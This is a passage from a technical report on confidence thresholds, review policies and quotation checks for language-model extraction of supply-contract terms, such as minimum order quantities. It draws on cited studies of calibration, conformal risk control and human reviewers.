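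Adding points also lets easy checks make up for a failed important one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves a related result for whole systems: under any weighted average, one system can outscore another while doing worse on a critical measure. Lonkar's remedy is a separate limit for each critical measure. For a single field, the equivalent is to make the label check compulsory, so that valid formatting cannot make up for failing it.

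Răduță and colleagues' tests also provide evidence against fixed weights. They built a simpler matching score and applied it to 2,700 model responses, including summaries and answers to questions. It had an AUC of 0.640, compared with 0.846 and 0.843 for two language models acting as judges. Averaging the matching score with each judge's score gave 0.841 and 0.837, slightly worse than each judge alone. They conclude that a real system should learn the weights or let either signal block a value.

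### Setting the threshold from costs

Once a score is calibrated, the costs determine the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that a value is right, $L$ the loss if the system accepts a wrong one, and $c$ the cost of having a person review it. Accepting the value costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Reviewing it costs $c$, if the reviewer always finds the right answer. Accepting is at least as cheap when $(1-p)L \le c$, or

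$$p \ge 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a review costs 6. In the two-supplier example, missing a real minimum of 150 cost 720 and inventing one cost 180. The thresholds are

$$1 - \frac{6}{720} = 0.992 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{6}{180} = 0.967.$$

The threshold for the same field therefore depends on the answer. A confidence of 0.967 is enough if the model returns 150, where the risk is an invented minimum, but "no minimum" needs 0.992 because the risk is that the model missed one.

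Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewed value is still wrong with probability $r$, Lonkar's version of the rule sends a field to review only when

$$p < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

In a timing study by Munim and colleagues, one of 60 index pages still had an error after a person had checked the model's draft. With $r = 1/60$, the thresholds drop to 0.975 and 0.950. This rate probably lowers them too far, because a reviewer is less likely to leave an error in a value that was almost certainly right.

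These thresholds are too fine for most simple scores. Agreement over five runs cannot take a value between 0.8 and 1, so it cannot distinguish a field at 0.97 from one at 0.99.

### The errors that remain

The share of all fields that are wrong and are accepted without review is the acceptance rate times the error rate among accepted fields. Per 1,000 fields, a gate that accepts half of them with a 2% error rate lets through 10 wrong values and sends 500 fields to review. A gate that accepts every field with a 1% error rate also lets through 10 wrong values but sends none to review.

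Munim and colleagues' deployed system gives an index page a quick check instead of a full review if every field's lowest token probability is at least 0.99. This selects 52.8% of pages, of which 99.3% are entirely correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.965 selects 70.2%, of which 98.7% are correct. Of all pages, 86.8% are correct.

Suppose 1,000 MOQ fields behaved like these pages, the gate accepted the selected ones without any check, and reviewers were perfect.

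| Rule | Reviews | Wrong values accepted | Cost if an error costs 180 | Cost if an error costs 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Accept at 0.99 | 472 | 3.7 | 3,498 | 5,496 |
| Accept at 0.965 | 298 | 9.1 | 3,426 | 8,340 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 132 | 23,760 | 95,040 |

At a loss of 180, the two cut-offs perform almost equally. At 720, the looser one is worse than reviewing everything, even though 98.7% of the values it accepts are correct.

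The formula applies to each field, not to the average of the accepted group. Moving the cut-off from 0.99 to 0.965 adds 174 fields with about 5.4 errors, so 96.9% of the added fields are right. That is just above the 96.7% needed at a loss of 180 and far below the 99.2% needed at 720. Averaging the added fields with the safer ones hides their lower accuracy.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

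In *selective prediction*, a system answers only the cases it is most sure of. Raising the confidence threshold can never increase the acceptance rate, but as Lonkar notes, it does not always reduce the error rate among accepted fields, because a bad scoring method can give wrong values the highest scores.

*Conformal risk control* adds a guarantee by choosing the threshold on labelled fields that played no part in training the score. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a procedure that works as follows:

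1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, $\alpha$, and a tolerated chance of failure, $\delta$.
2. Start with a high threshold and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate among the accepted fields, allowing for chance.
3. Lower the threshold in steps while this limit stays at or below $\alpha$.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

If the new and labelled fields are drawn independently from the same population, the chance that the chosen threshold has a true error rate above $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the score, though a poor score leads to few or no accepted fields.

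The threshold needs a margin for chance. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, included no such margin and chose the lowest threshold at which the error rate on their labelled radiology findings was no more than 10%. On the other half of the data, 87.6% of the findings accepted from GPT-4.1 and 87.0% of those from Llama 4 Maverick were right, below the intended 90%.

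A simple case shows how much data a strict limit needs. Suppose a person checks $n$ accepted fields and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $U$, the chance of this would be $(1-U)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 0.967 threshold corresponds to an error rate of 1 in 30, and it takes 89 checks without an error to show that the rate is below that. The 0.992 threshold corresponds to 1 in 120 and takes 358 error-free checks. Lonkar calculates that a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. ExtractConf's top band had one error in about 110 fields, so the upper limit on its error rate is about 4%, which is too high for either MOQ threshold.

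Each field needs more checks when a schema has more fields. If a company sets a separate 95% confidence limit on the error rate of each of the 26 fields in a contract schema, it should allow for one or two of the limits being wrong. To be 95% sure of all 26 at once, it can divide the 5% chance of a wrong limit equally among them. Each field then needs 748 error-free checks, instead of 358, to support a limit of 1 error in 120.

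Applying one error limit to all fields together requires less data but can hide a field with many errors. On US drug labels, Shrestha and Kim found that 97.7% of GPT-4.1's extractions were correct, as judged by another language model, so a 5% error limit let the system accept everything. But only 74.3% were correct in the section on use in children. No threshold for that section alone met the limit, so the system accepted nothing from it.

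No method can accept more fields than the model's accuracy allows. If a share $\mu$ of all values is wrong and the limit is $\alpha$, Kotte shows that the gate must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them. With ExtractConf's 26.6% failures and a limit of 0.9%, that is 26%, so an accuracy of 99.1% was possible for at most 74% of the fields. Even that would take a perfect ranking. A better score can bring a company closer to this ceiling, but only a more accurate extractor can raise it.

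### New layouts

The guarantee depends on new documents resembling the labelled ones, and a new supplier's form may not. In 16 tests, Kotte set thresholds on one dataset to keep the error rate within 10%, then applied them to another. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of the tests. The changes between datasets were severe. The models were wrong on 40 to 84% of the new cases, so any threshold that met the limit would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers.

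The land records are a milder case. Munim and colleagues chose the 0.965 cut-off because it reached 99% accuracy on one group of villages. On new villages in the same district, it reached 98.7%. A cut-off of 0.989, chosen with a margin for chance, reached 99.2% on the new villages overall, but none of their rules kept accuracy at 99% in every village while still selecting a useful share of pages.

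New layouts can make a score worse at ranking correct values above incorrect ones, as well as harm its calibration. P M and colleagues found that the AUC for whether a value was correct fell from 0.91–0.94 on familiar documents to 0.61–0.62 on shareholder notices. Jin and colleagues' score has a similar weakness because it relies heavily on where a field appeared in similar past documents. They argue that a bank rarely sees a truly new form and that their gate would send such a form's fields to review. The lower score makes review likely, but their guarantee does not cover this case.

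A sample also provides less information when its documents are similar. If 358 error-free checks all come from three suppliers' templates, they provide little evidence about a fourth supplier. Lonkar warns that treating documents from one template as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. A company should therefore sample across suppliers and put all of each supplier's documents in either the training set or the test set, not both.

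Continuous checking can restore some protection. Kotte also tested a monitor that gets feedback on the correct value of every field, including those it withholds, and accepts a field only while the evidence so far indicates that it is staying within the limit. The monitor never exceeded the limit in the 16 tests. Kotte proves that no method can give the same guarantee if it gets feedback only on the fields it accepts, because it might have to accept wrong values to detect that the documents had changed.

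A person should therefore review every document from a new supplier at first. If a wrong MOQ costs 180, it would take at least 89 error-free documents in the new layout to show that the error rate is below 1 in 30. A supplier that sends one addendum a year will never reach that number, so a person should keep reviewing its fields.

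## What should happen to a field that fails the check?

When a gate withholds a minimum order quantity (MOQ), the optimiser still has to decide what to order. The system can drop the field, insert a default, search the documents again, use a cautious value, stop the decision or ask a person. Dropping the field can do more harm than the error the gate guards against, even though it looks neutral.

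### Dropping a field changes the decision

A withheld value may well be true, because the model may have read the clause correctly but miscopied the quotation. Dropping a true limit lets the optimiser choose orders that the contract forbids, just as missing it during extraction would.

In the two-supplier example, ignoring a real minimum of 150 costs 720, and obeying an invented one costs 180. Let $q$ be the probability that the withheld minimum is real. Dropping it costs $720q$ on average and keeping it costs $180(1-q)$, so keeping it is cheaper whenever $q$ is above 0.2. If asking a reviewer costs 6 and always gets the right answer, asking is cheapest for any $q$ between about 0.008 and 0.967.

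The effect of dropping a field also depends on the other fields. In the supply addendum, the price list starts at 100 units, and the optimiser must pick a price tier for every order. Without the MOQ, the smallest possible order is therefore 100 units rather than one, but that is still below the true minimum. If the whole price list is dropped, the optimiser cannot order from this supplier because it has no tier to pick.

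Agarwal gives more than one rule for a field that fails the check. One is "no evidence, no effect". Under the policy on human confirmation, the system instead asks a person. The pseudocode is closer to this policy. It searches for evidence and extracts the field again until the field passes or the loop reaches its limit. If the field still fails at the limit, the system hands the case to a person.

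Blocking a field is safe if its value would have given the buyer more freedom and the buyer can still meet demand without it. If the value would have restricted the buyer, the system should ask.

| Withheld field | What the optimiser does without it | Safe to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to use a substitute part | Uses only the original part | Yes, at a possible extra cost |
| Clause that lowers the MOQ after 600 units | Keeps the MOQ at 150 | Yes, at a possible extra cost |
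| Discount for 150 units or more | Plans with the higher price | Yes, at a possible extra cost |
| MOQ | May order too little | No |
| Monthly cap | May order too much | No |
| Lead time | Has no delivery date to plan with | No |

A default fills the gap with a value the developer chose without reading the contract. Agarwal's schema exempts default fields from the evidence requirement but does not list which fields may have a default. If a developer set the default minimum order quantity to zero, the system would ignore every minimum it couldn't prove. A strict default is safer. For example, Agarwal's system forbids substitute parts unless it has evidence of approval. The record should also label each default so a planner doesn't mistake it for a term of the contract.

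Stopping the decision makes sense when too little information remains. The Veterans Affairs tool needed this rule because it marked a maintenance contract for cancellation after extraction had returned "not found" for every field. A procurement system can often stop part of the plan and continue with the rest. If supplier A's minimum is in doubt, the optimiser can leave A out and buy the 60 units from B, which costs at most 180 more than the best order. Without a second supplier, the buyer's loss has no such limit, and a long wait for an answer may make the order late.

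### Contract2Plan's checks and repair loop

In Agarwal's design, Contract2Plan, each field also records a standard unit and the conditions under which the value applies. The fields pass through four layers of checks before the system issues a plan:

1. Code checks the form of the record. The supplier and part must have identifiers, the numbers must be plausible, the price thresholds must rise from tier to tier, and the dates must make sense.
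2. Each field needs a span that supports its value in context. The words "MOQ 100" fail if the heading above them limits the clause to a different product family.
3. Code groups the values that cover the same supplier, part, field, scope and dates. If they conflict, it tries to settle the matter by date, by explicit amendment wording and by document type, with a signed addendum ranking above a master agreement and a master agreement above an email.
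4. An optimiser tests whether any plan satisfies all the constraints together.

If no plan does, the optimiser looks for a minimal set of constraints that conflict with each other. Some solvers cannot do this, so the alternative is to let the constraints bend and measure how far they have to. If each constraint has the form $g_j(x) \le 0$, the solver finds

$$\min \sum_j w_j \xi_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(x) \le \xi_j,\;\; \xi_j \ge 0,$$

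where $\xi_j$ is the amount by which the plan breaks constraint $j$ and $w_j$ is the penalty for breaking it.

Suppose a buyer has room for 100 units, must order something, and has only one supplier, whose extracted MOQ is 150. Any order from 100 to 150 units breaks the two limits by 50 units in total. With equal penalties, all these orders have the same total penalty, so the solver's result shows that the MOQ and the storage limit conflict but not which number is wrong.

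The system then searches for new evidence on the disputed fields, re-extracts only those fields and rebuilds the model. If the clause is too complicated for this, it asks a person a narrow question, such as which addendum governs the MOQ for a given part after a given date.

This feasibility test cannot detect a dropped minimum, because removing a constraint never makes a feasible model infeasible. It also rarely detects an invented minimum if the model allows unlimited emergency purchases, since those can always meet demand. When the model is infeasible, one branch of the pseudocode's loop replaces conflicting values with the strictest one. This cannot make the model feasible, because a stricter limit never allows more plans.

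Searching again also gives a wrong value more chances to pass. Barrow and colleagues' best support check missed about 14% of unsupported values. If a contract has no MOQ and the model proposes an unsupported one on each of three attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.857^3 \approx 37\%,$$

assuming that the checker's mistakes are independent. Each attempt should therefore bring in new passages, and the system should accept "not stated" as an answer.

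### Three kinds of clause

Some conflicts between documents remain after the system has compared their dates and types. Agarwal allows the system to choose the strictest value automatically if it is known whether a larger or smaller value is stricter. Larger values are stricter for MOQs, lead times and minimum intervals between orders, while smaller values are stricter for shipment caps. For example, if one document gives an MOQ of 100 and another gives 150, the system uses 150.

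Eligibility rules, such as price breaks, need a different treatment because a price has no stricter direction that applies to every plan. The system instead makes the conditions for each price part of the optimisation model. Let $x$ and $z$ again be the order quantity and the switch that is 1 when the buyer orders. If $u_k$ is 1 when the order uses price tier $k$, and $\tau_k$ is the smallest order that qualifies for that tier, then

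$$\sum_k u_k = z, \qquad x \ge \sum_k \tau_k u_k.$$

Under the addendum, the supplier charges $12.00 per unit from 100 units and $11.30 from 150, so an order of 120 units does not qualify for the lower price. But the constraint enforces only the thresholds the system extracted. If the model misreads 150 as 100, the optimiser will plan 120 units at $11.30 and the supplier will bill $12.00.

The remaining clauses contain exceptions, rebates, penalties or approvals. For example, a penalty for late delivery may not apply during a strike, and no single cautious number can represent that rule. Agarwal's system sends these clauses to a person unless information about which document takes precedence is enough to resolve them.

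The addendum's volume clause, which lowers the MOQ from 150 to 100 after 600 units in a quarter, lies between these categories. If the system tracks the quarter's purchases, it can write the condition into the model. Otherwise, it can keep the MOQ at 150 or ask. Keeping it at 150 complies with the contract but can waste money. A buyer who has passed 600 units and needs 120 more could get them for $1,440, but the system would order 150 for $1,695, spending an extra $255 on 30 units the buyer may not use.

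### When the strictest value is safe

Agarwal's theorem states when taking the strictest value cannot break the contract. Let $V$ be the set of candidate values for an MOQ, $c^\star$ the true value and $F(c)$ the set of plans that a minimum of $c$ allows. The system uses $\hat c = \max V$. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The true value is among the candidates. This is *retrieval completeness*, which Agarwal calls coverage.
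- The encoding is *monotone*, which means that a stricter number never allows a plan that a looser number forbids.

The proof follows directly. If $c^\star$ is in $V$, the maximum is at least as large, and monotonicity does the rest:

$$c^\star \in V \;\Rightarrow\; \hat c \ge c^\star \;\Rightarrow\; F(\hat c) \subseteq F(c^\star).$$

The same argument applies to every limit where one direction is stricter, with caps merged by taking the smallest candidate. A plan that satisfies all the merged limits therefore satisfies all the true ones. For example, if the candidates for a minimum order are 100 and 150 units, the buyer orders either nothing or at least 150, which is allowed whichever value is true.

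The first assumption fails if the search misses an addendum. If it finds just the master agreement, the only candidate is 100, and the optimiser may order 120 units when the true minimum is 150. Agarwal acknowledges that no merge can correct this.

The theorem also requires the candidates to include the right value, so finding the right clause is not enough. If the model reads the addendum but returns 100, the candidates still don't include 150. Agarwal's simulation has this kind of error in 112 of its 500 contracts, where the extracted MOQ was too low. Each contract had just one extracted value, so the merge rule would have left all 112 unchanged.

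A different problem arises when one of the candidates does not apply. Suppose the search also finds an MOQ of 1,500 for another part and the scope check misses the difference. The candidates are now 100, 150 and 1,500, and the merge returns 1,500. The plan is still safe in the theorem's sense, because it obeys the true minimum of 150, but it can be expensive. If the buyer in the two-supplier example needs 200 units, A would supply them for 2,000. With A's minimum recorded as 1,500, the optimiser buys from B for 2,600, so the regret is 600 on every such order.

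The addendum makes the error harder to notice, because it also limits shipments to 250 units a month. No order can be both at least 1,500 and at most 250, so the optimiser stops buying from this supplier. If another source can meet demand, the model remains feasible and the system issues the plan without a warning.

A wider search is more likely to find the right addendum but also more likely to find an irrelevant 1,500, so the merge rule needs a good scope check as well as a thorough search. Running the optimiser once for each candidate value shows which conflicts affect the order. For a need of 200 units, minimums of 100 and 150 lead to the same order, so nobody has to settle that conflict. A minimum of 1,500 changes the order, so it is worth asking about. Agarwal's system already attaches a note to each major recommendation that identifies which change in a constraint would alter it, and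 a reviewer could use that note to decide which fields to read first.

The monotonicity assumption can fail too, even for lead times, which Agarwal lists among the safe cases. Suppose a warehouse holds at most 100 units and the buyer uses 50 per period. With 100 units in stock, the buyer orders another 100, planning for a cautious lead time of two periods. If the delivery takes only one period, 50 units are still in stock when it arrives, and a plan that would have worked with the longer lead time now needs space for 150. A system with storage limits or perishable goods should therefore test an early delivery as well as a late one.

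### Proving that a clause is absent

Agarwal's schema accepts an empty MOQ only if the contract states that there is no minimum, but it has no similar rule for the monthly cap. If extraction misses the cap, the field might be left empty and still pass the evidence check, and the optimiser would then have no monthly limit.

When a field is filled in because the source doesn't mention something, there is no passage to quote. *Fast Evidence Extraction for Grounded Language Model Outputs* (Mani, Liang and Lipton, 2024) describes this problem in notes that a language model writes from doctor-patient conversations. The physical examination section contains the line "No clubbing or cyanosis" (two possible signs of poor oxygen supply) by default, and the line changes only if the conversation mentions a problem. The only complete evidence that nobody mentioned one is the entire transcript.

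The record for a silent field should therefore list what the system searched, including document versions, exhibits and any pages it could not read. How much an empty search proves depends on how common the clause is. Let $\pi$ be the share of similar contracts that have a minimum and $r$ the probability that the search finds a minimum when there is one. If the search never reports a minimum that isn't there, the chance that a contract has one after an empty search is

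$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose 80% of a company's supply contracts have a minimum and the search finds 90% of those minimums. After an empty search, there is still a 29% chance that the contract has a minimum. If only 10% of contracts have one, the chance is 1.1%. To accept "no minimum" at the 99.2% confidence required in the two-supplier example, the search must find 99.8% of minimums in the first case and 92.4% in the second. A system should therefore be cautious about concluding from an empty search that a common clause is absent, even if the search usually works.

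A company can measure $r$ only on contracts that people have read in full. It also needs to test contracts that lack the clause. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of one extraction model on expert-labelled contracts, separately reports the model's behaviour on questions with no answer.

The merge rule must also distinguish "none" from "not stated". For a minimum order quantity, "none" can count as a candidate value of zero, but "not stated" should add no candidate. For a cap, the rule takes the smallest value, so storing "not stated" as zero would block every order from that supplier.

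### Does showing the evidence help reviewers?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested how different kinds of supporting information affect human review. They recruited 162 people online and gave each 15 extracted answers about three news articles on animal conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had prompted a language model to write plausible errors, then edited them to match the style of the correct answers. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant to the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

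The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report.

| Information available | Seconds per answer | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 74 | 9 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 81 | 16 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 41 | 2 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw an explanation accepted nearly everything, including most of the errors. Compared with the paragraphs, the explanations saved about 13 minutes per 100 answers but let through 12 more errors. Even at the lower loss of 180 per wrong MOQ, those errors would cost 2,160, far more than 13 minutes of work is worth to a company.

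The explanations were one-sided because the prompt told the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. But participants had read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. A more balanced explanation might do less harm. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, accuracy was significantly higher with the full text than with the explanations, so a reviewer should be able to open the whole contract from the quotation.

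*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) found a larger benefit from exact links. Twenty participants answered questions about medical notes using summaries that contained real errors made by GPT-4. When they could point at a phrase in the summary and see the matching passage highlighted in the note, 70% of their answers were correct (about 28 of 40), compared with 12.5% (about 5 of 40) without the links. The questions were deliberately tricky, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work. With summaries that experts had checked, accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

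More detailed evidence doesn't always change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers at NASA edit text a language model had written about scientific papers. One interface linked the model's answers to source passages. The other broke both the answers and the papers into separate claims, and marked claims that the papers didn't support or the answers left out. The detailed version lowered trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants kept about as much of the original text (a score of 0.75, compared with 0.73) and found that version harder to use. A company should therefore judge a review screen by the errors people correct, not by how sceptical they say they are.

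The evidence should also be visible without a search. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. They rated the underlying documents as the most useful information, but used them less when the system also supplied an explanation. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on a source link only 22–28% of the time.

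### Errors that reviewers miss

Other experiments compare people who review a machine's draft with people who do the whole task themselves, so they show the value of the combined system but don't isolate the effect of the evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers decided whether debt cases met a court's requirements, with and without an assistant that cited the case documents. Across 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, to roughly 94%, and cut review time by more than 25%. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62%.

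In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison during six real reviews of medical research. They compared data extracted by a person with data extracted by an early version of Claude and then checked by a person. Across 9,341 items, accuracy was 91.0% with the model and 89.0% without it, and using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

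Omissions were the most common error with both methods. After human checking, the model-assisted records still lacked 10.6% of the items they should have contained, while only 0.8% of the items they did contain were false. *FlowExtract* (2026), a study of maintenance diagrams, recommends that systems extract cautiously because people notice missing information more easily than wrong information. The omissions complicate that advice, because a reviewer can notice an empty box in a form but won't notice an addendum that never reached the screen.

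Blank fields also need to stand out. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) held a small workshop for *EndoExtract*, a system for ultrasound reports. One participant preferred a blank to an unsupported value but wanted the software to mark the blanks so that nobody had to hunt for them. The same participant worried that highlighted evidence could give false reassurance and encourage people to skim.

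That system requires review of only five fields that need clinical interpretation and automatically accepts more than 150 numerical fields, because the staff trusted numbers more. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of the same kind of report, gives some support for this division. The model got 92.7% of numerical fields right, but 77.3% of fields with a fixed set of categories. The same policy would be risky for a supply contract, because even the lower threshold for accepting an MOQ in the two-supplier example is 96.7% confidence.

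People are also likely to accept a value because the system proposed it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

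For a field where an error would have serious consequences, a reviewer can read the clause and enter a value before seeing the model's answer. This takes longer than approving a draft, but the model's mistake then gets through only if the reviewer independently makes the same one. Older evidence suggests that a second language model is a weaker safeguard than a person. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) reports a test in which a model reviewed the study's own extracted data after errors had been planted in it. The model found few of the errors, though its comments were confident and cited page numbers.

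## Which wrong values arrive with a genuine quotation?

A value can be wrong even when its quotation is genuine and seems to support it. The passage may describe a different part, come from last year's contract or have an exception two clauses later. The passage itself may also be false. Checking quotations doesn't catch missing fields, because they have no quotation to check.

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested ten small open models, with 7 to 21 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions about 90 annual and quarterly reports from large US companies. Each answer had to include a number, a page and a verbatim quotation containing the number, and software checked all three. On the 875 questions for which the right figure was on the pages supplied, the models together gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. Of these, 57% had the right digits with the wrong scale or unit, 30% had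 a figure from another period or column of the right line, and 13% had a figure for a different item. Another 73 answers gave a figure, again with a genuine quotation, when the right response was "not found".

Nandula sorted the errors with fixed rules and did not do a planned manual check of the categories. The models are far weaker than the leading ones, so the kinds of error are more informative than their number.

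### Real numbers attached to the wrong thing

One of Nandula's questions asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 30, 2025. The model quoted the line "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145" and returned −2,874, but the right figure was 3,145. The location check passes because the line is in the filing. A support check that reads only the line would probably pass too, because the line doesn't show which period each number belongs to.

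Nandula suggests having the model also quote the column heading and the statement of units, and checking that both apply to the chosen figure. That should catch many of these errors, but Nandula did not test it, and for 30 of the questions the page had no statement of units to quote. Longer reasoning reduced the number of wrong answers that passed every check from 427 to 243 across the five models that offer it, but they generated 8 to 67 times as much text.

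How much of the document the software searches also matters. When Tesseract Academy (2026) tested known errors in answers about company filings, looking for the number on the cited page caught 57.4% of them, while looking anywhere in the filing caught 3.6%. The median filing had 1,270 distinct numbers, compared with 69 on the cited page, so a wrong number nearly always appears somewhere in the filing by coincidence.

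Some correct answers are calculated, so a developer might accept a number missing from the quotation if arithmetic on the quoted numbers can produce it. In the same research, 629 of 638 missing numbers passed this test, and 45.8% of those were wrong. The answers that failed were wrong less often, but there were only nine. Some calculation will nearly always fit, so a gate needs the specific calculation behind the value.

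The problem grows when several fields have to belong together. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. For each result, researchers record which variable predicts which, the statistical method, any conditions, and the *effect size* (the strength of the relationship). In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and a large open model, Qwen3-VL, on 52 papers from five disciplines. The table gives the average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model returns wrong records or misses real ones.

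| What the model had to return | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Predictor and outcome | 0.26 |
| Predictor, outcome and method | 0.21 |
| Predictor, outcome, method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

The models often found the right parts but combined them wrongly. When they read one paper at a time, 21.6% of the wrong records that included a method matched a real pair of variables with a method, effect size or condition from another analysis in the same paper. Across all tasks with a predictor and an outcome, 15.5% of the wrong records had the two exactly reversed.

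The score of zero is doubtful because Tan and D'Souza also report that the models found a third or more of the complete records in many papers. The two results probably come from different matching rules. The decline from one field to three is clear even without the zero.

A separate quotation for each field, which Tan and D'Souza did not ask for, would have caught few of these errors, because every value in a mixed-up record does appear in the paper. A supply contract that covers ten parts poses the same risk, since a record could combine one part's MOQ with another part's lead time and have a genuine quotation for both. The gate should check the record as a whole, for example by requiring every quotation to come from a row or clause that names the same part.

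### The right wording in the wrong document

Suppose a company keeps a supplier's agreements for 2024, 2025 and 2026 in one folder. All three contain the same sentence about the minimum order, but with different numbers. If the model quotes the 2024 agreement, the value passes both checks because that agreement does set that minimum.

The company Seekr tested this kind of confusion with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, according to *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row covers only the questions that the models answered.

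| Documents supplied | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct statement alone | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| The results of a search through all the statements | 37.1 | 30.4 |

Most of the drop in the last row came from searches that selected the wrong statement. In the middle row, the model gave more wrong answers even though it had the correct statement.

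The evidence for that second problem is weak. On 80 questions, Llama's score fell by eight answers and Qwen's by four. Even if the extra statements had no effect, a net change of four answers would occur by chance at least one time in eight. Both models are about two years old. A bad search had a much larger effect, which is harder to dismiss.

A company can avoid both problems by choosing the document before the model reads anything. Code can filter documents by supplier, part and date, using records the company already keeps, and the gate can reject quotations from any other document. If several documents apply, the model reads them one at a time and code compares the results. Tan and D'Souza found that reading papers separately rather than together raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.35 for Qwen3-VL, but only from 0.24 to 0.28 for GPT-5.2.

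Filtering relies on accurate records, so it fails when a contract is filed under the wrong year. The newest agreement also isn't always the one that applies. An order placed in December 2025 may arrive in 2026 and still fall under the 2025 terms. The support check can provide a second defence if the hypothesis includes the order date and software adds the document's title and validity dates to the passage.

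### Exceptions and amendments

An exception can make a genuine quotation misleading. The supply addendum lowers the MOQ from 150 to 100 once the buyer has taken 600 units in a quarter. Suppose a further clause suspended this reduction from August to October. A buyer who had taken 700 units that quarter and ordered again in September would face a minimum of 150. A model could wrongly return 100 and support it with an exact quotation of the volume clause.

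In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on rules with this structure, in which a requirement applies unless an exception holds, and something else can cancel the exception. The models had the full text of the rules. On simpler rules that offered several ways to reach the same result, leading models got all 43 cases right.

Nested exceptions were harder. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Simpson and colleagues ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. A confidence score based on agreement between runs would have been at its maximum for these errors. Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, leaving only 44 of the 68 answers correct.

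When Simpson and colleagues repeated the original test in April, Opus 4.6 got all but one of the spacecraft cases right, although its name and version had not changed. Newer models have come out since, so the March result is weak evidence about what leading models get wrong now. The retest also shows that a provider can change a model's accuracy without notice. Accuracy improved this time, but a company that relies on a measured error rate should still keep a fixed set of test contracts and rerun it regularly.

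Simpson and colleagues propose having a language model translate the rules into formal logic once, having experts test the translation, and using a solver to apply it to every case. The solver matched the expected answer in all 225 cases of their benchmark, but this follows from the design, because the solver executes the same formal rules that the benchmark uses as its standard. On 20 additional insurance cases, one configuration of GPT-5.4 also answered every case correctly, while three other model configurations failed the same case.

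A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal tasks. The solver was more accurate on these cases than each of three leading models. Simpson and colleagues chose the nine LegalBench tasks, and their company, Aethis, is piloting the system in UK immigration cases.

For a contract, the same idea means extracting the conditions as well as the numbers. With the suspension clause, the addendum would need four fields in place of one: the ordinary minimum, the reduced minimum, the quantity that triggers the reduction and the excluded months. Each would have its own quotation. If $Q$ is the number of units already taken in the quarter, code then works out

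$$\text{MOQ} = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } Q \ge 600 \text{ and the month is not August, September or October,}\\ 150 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the model overlooked the suspension clause, the code will repeat that error every time the clause applies. A person should therefore test the rule on a few orders whose correct minimum is known, including at least one for each exception.

Amendments are harder to notice because they are often in another file and may not repeat the term they change. An amendment might read "Clause 4.2 is deleted", and a model can still quote clause 4.2 accurately from the original contract. Some of the inflated contract values in the Veterans Affairs tool similarly came from outdated versions. A company can reduce this risk by applying each amendment to the contract first and giving the model only the consolidated text. A mistake in that text would affect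 every field that depends on it, but a person has to check each amendment only once.

### Quotations found after the answer

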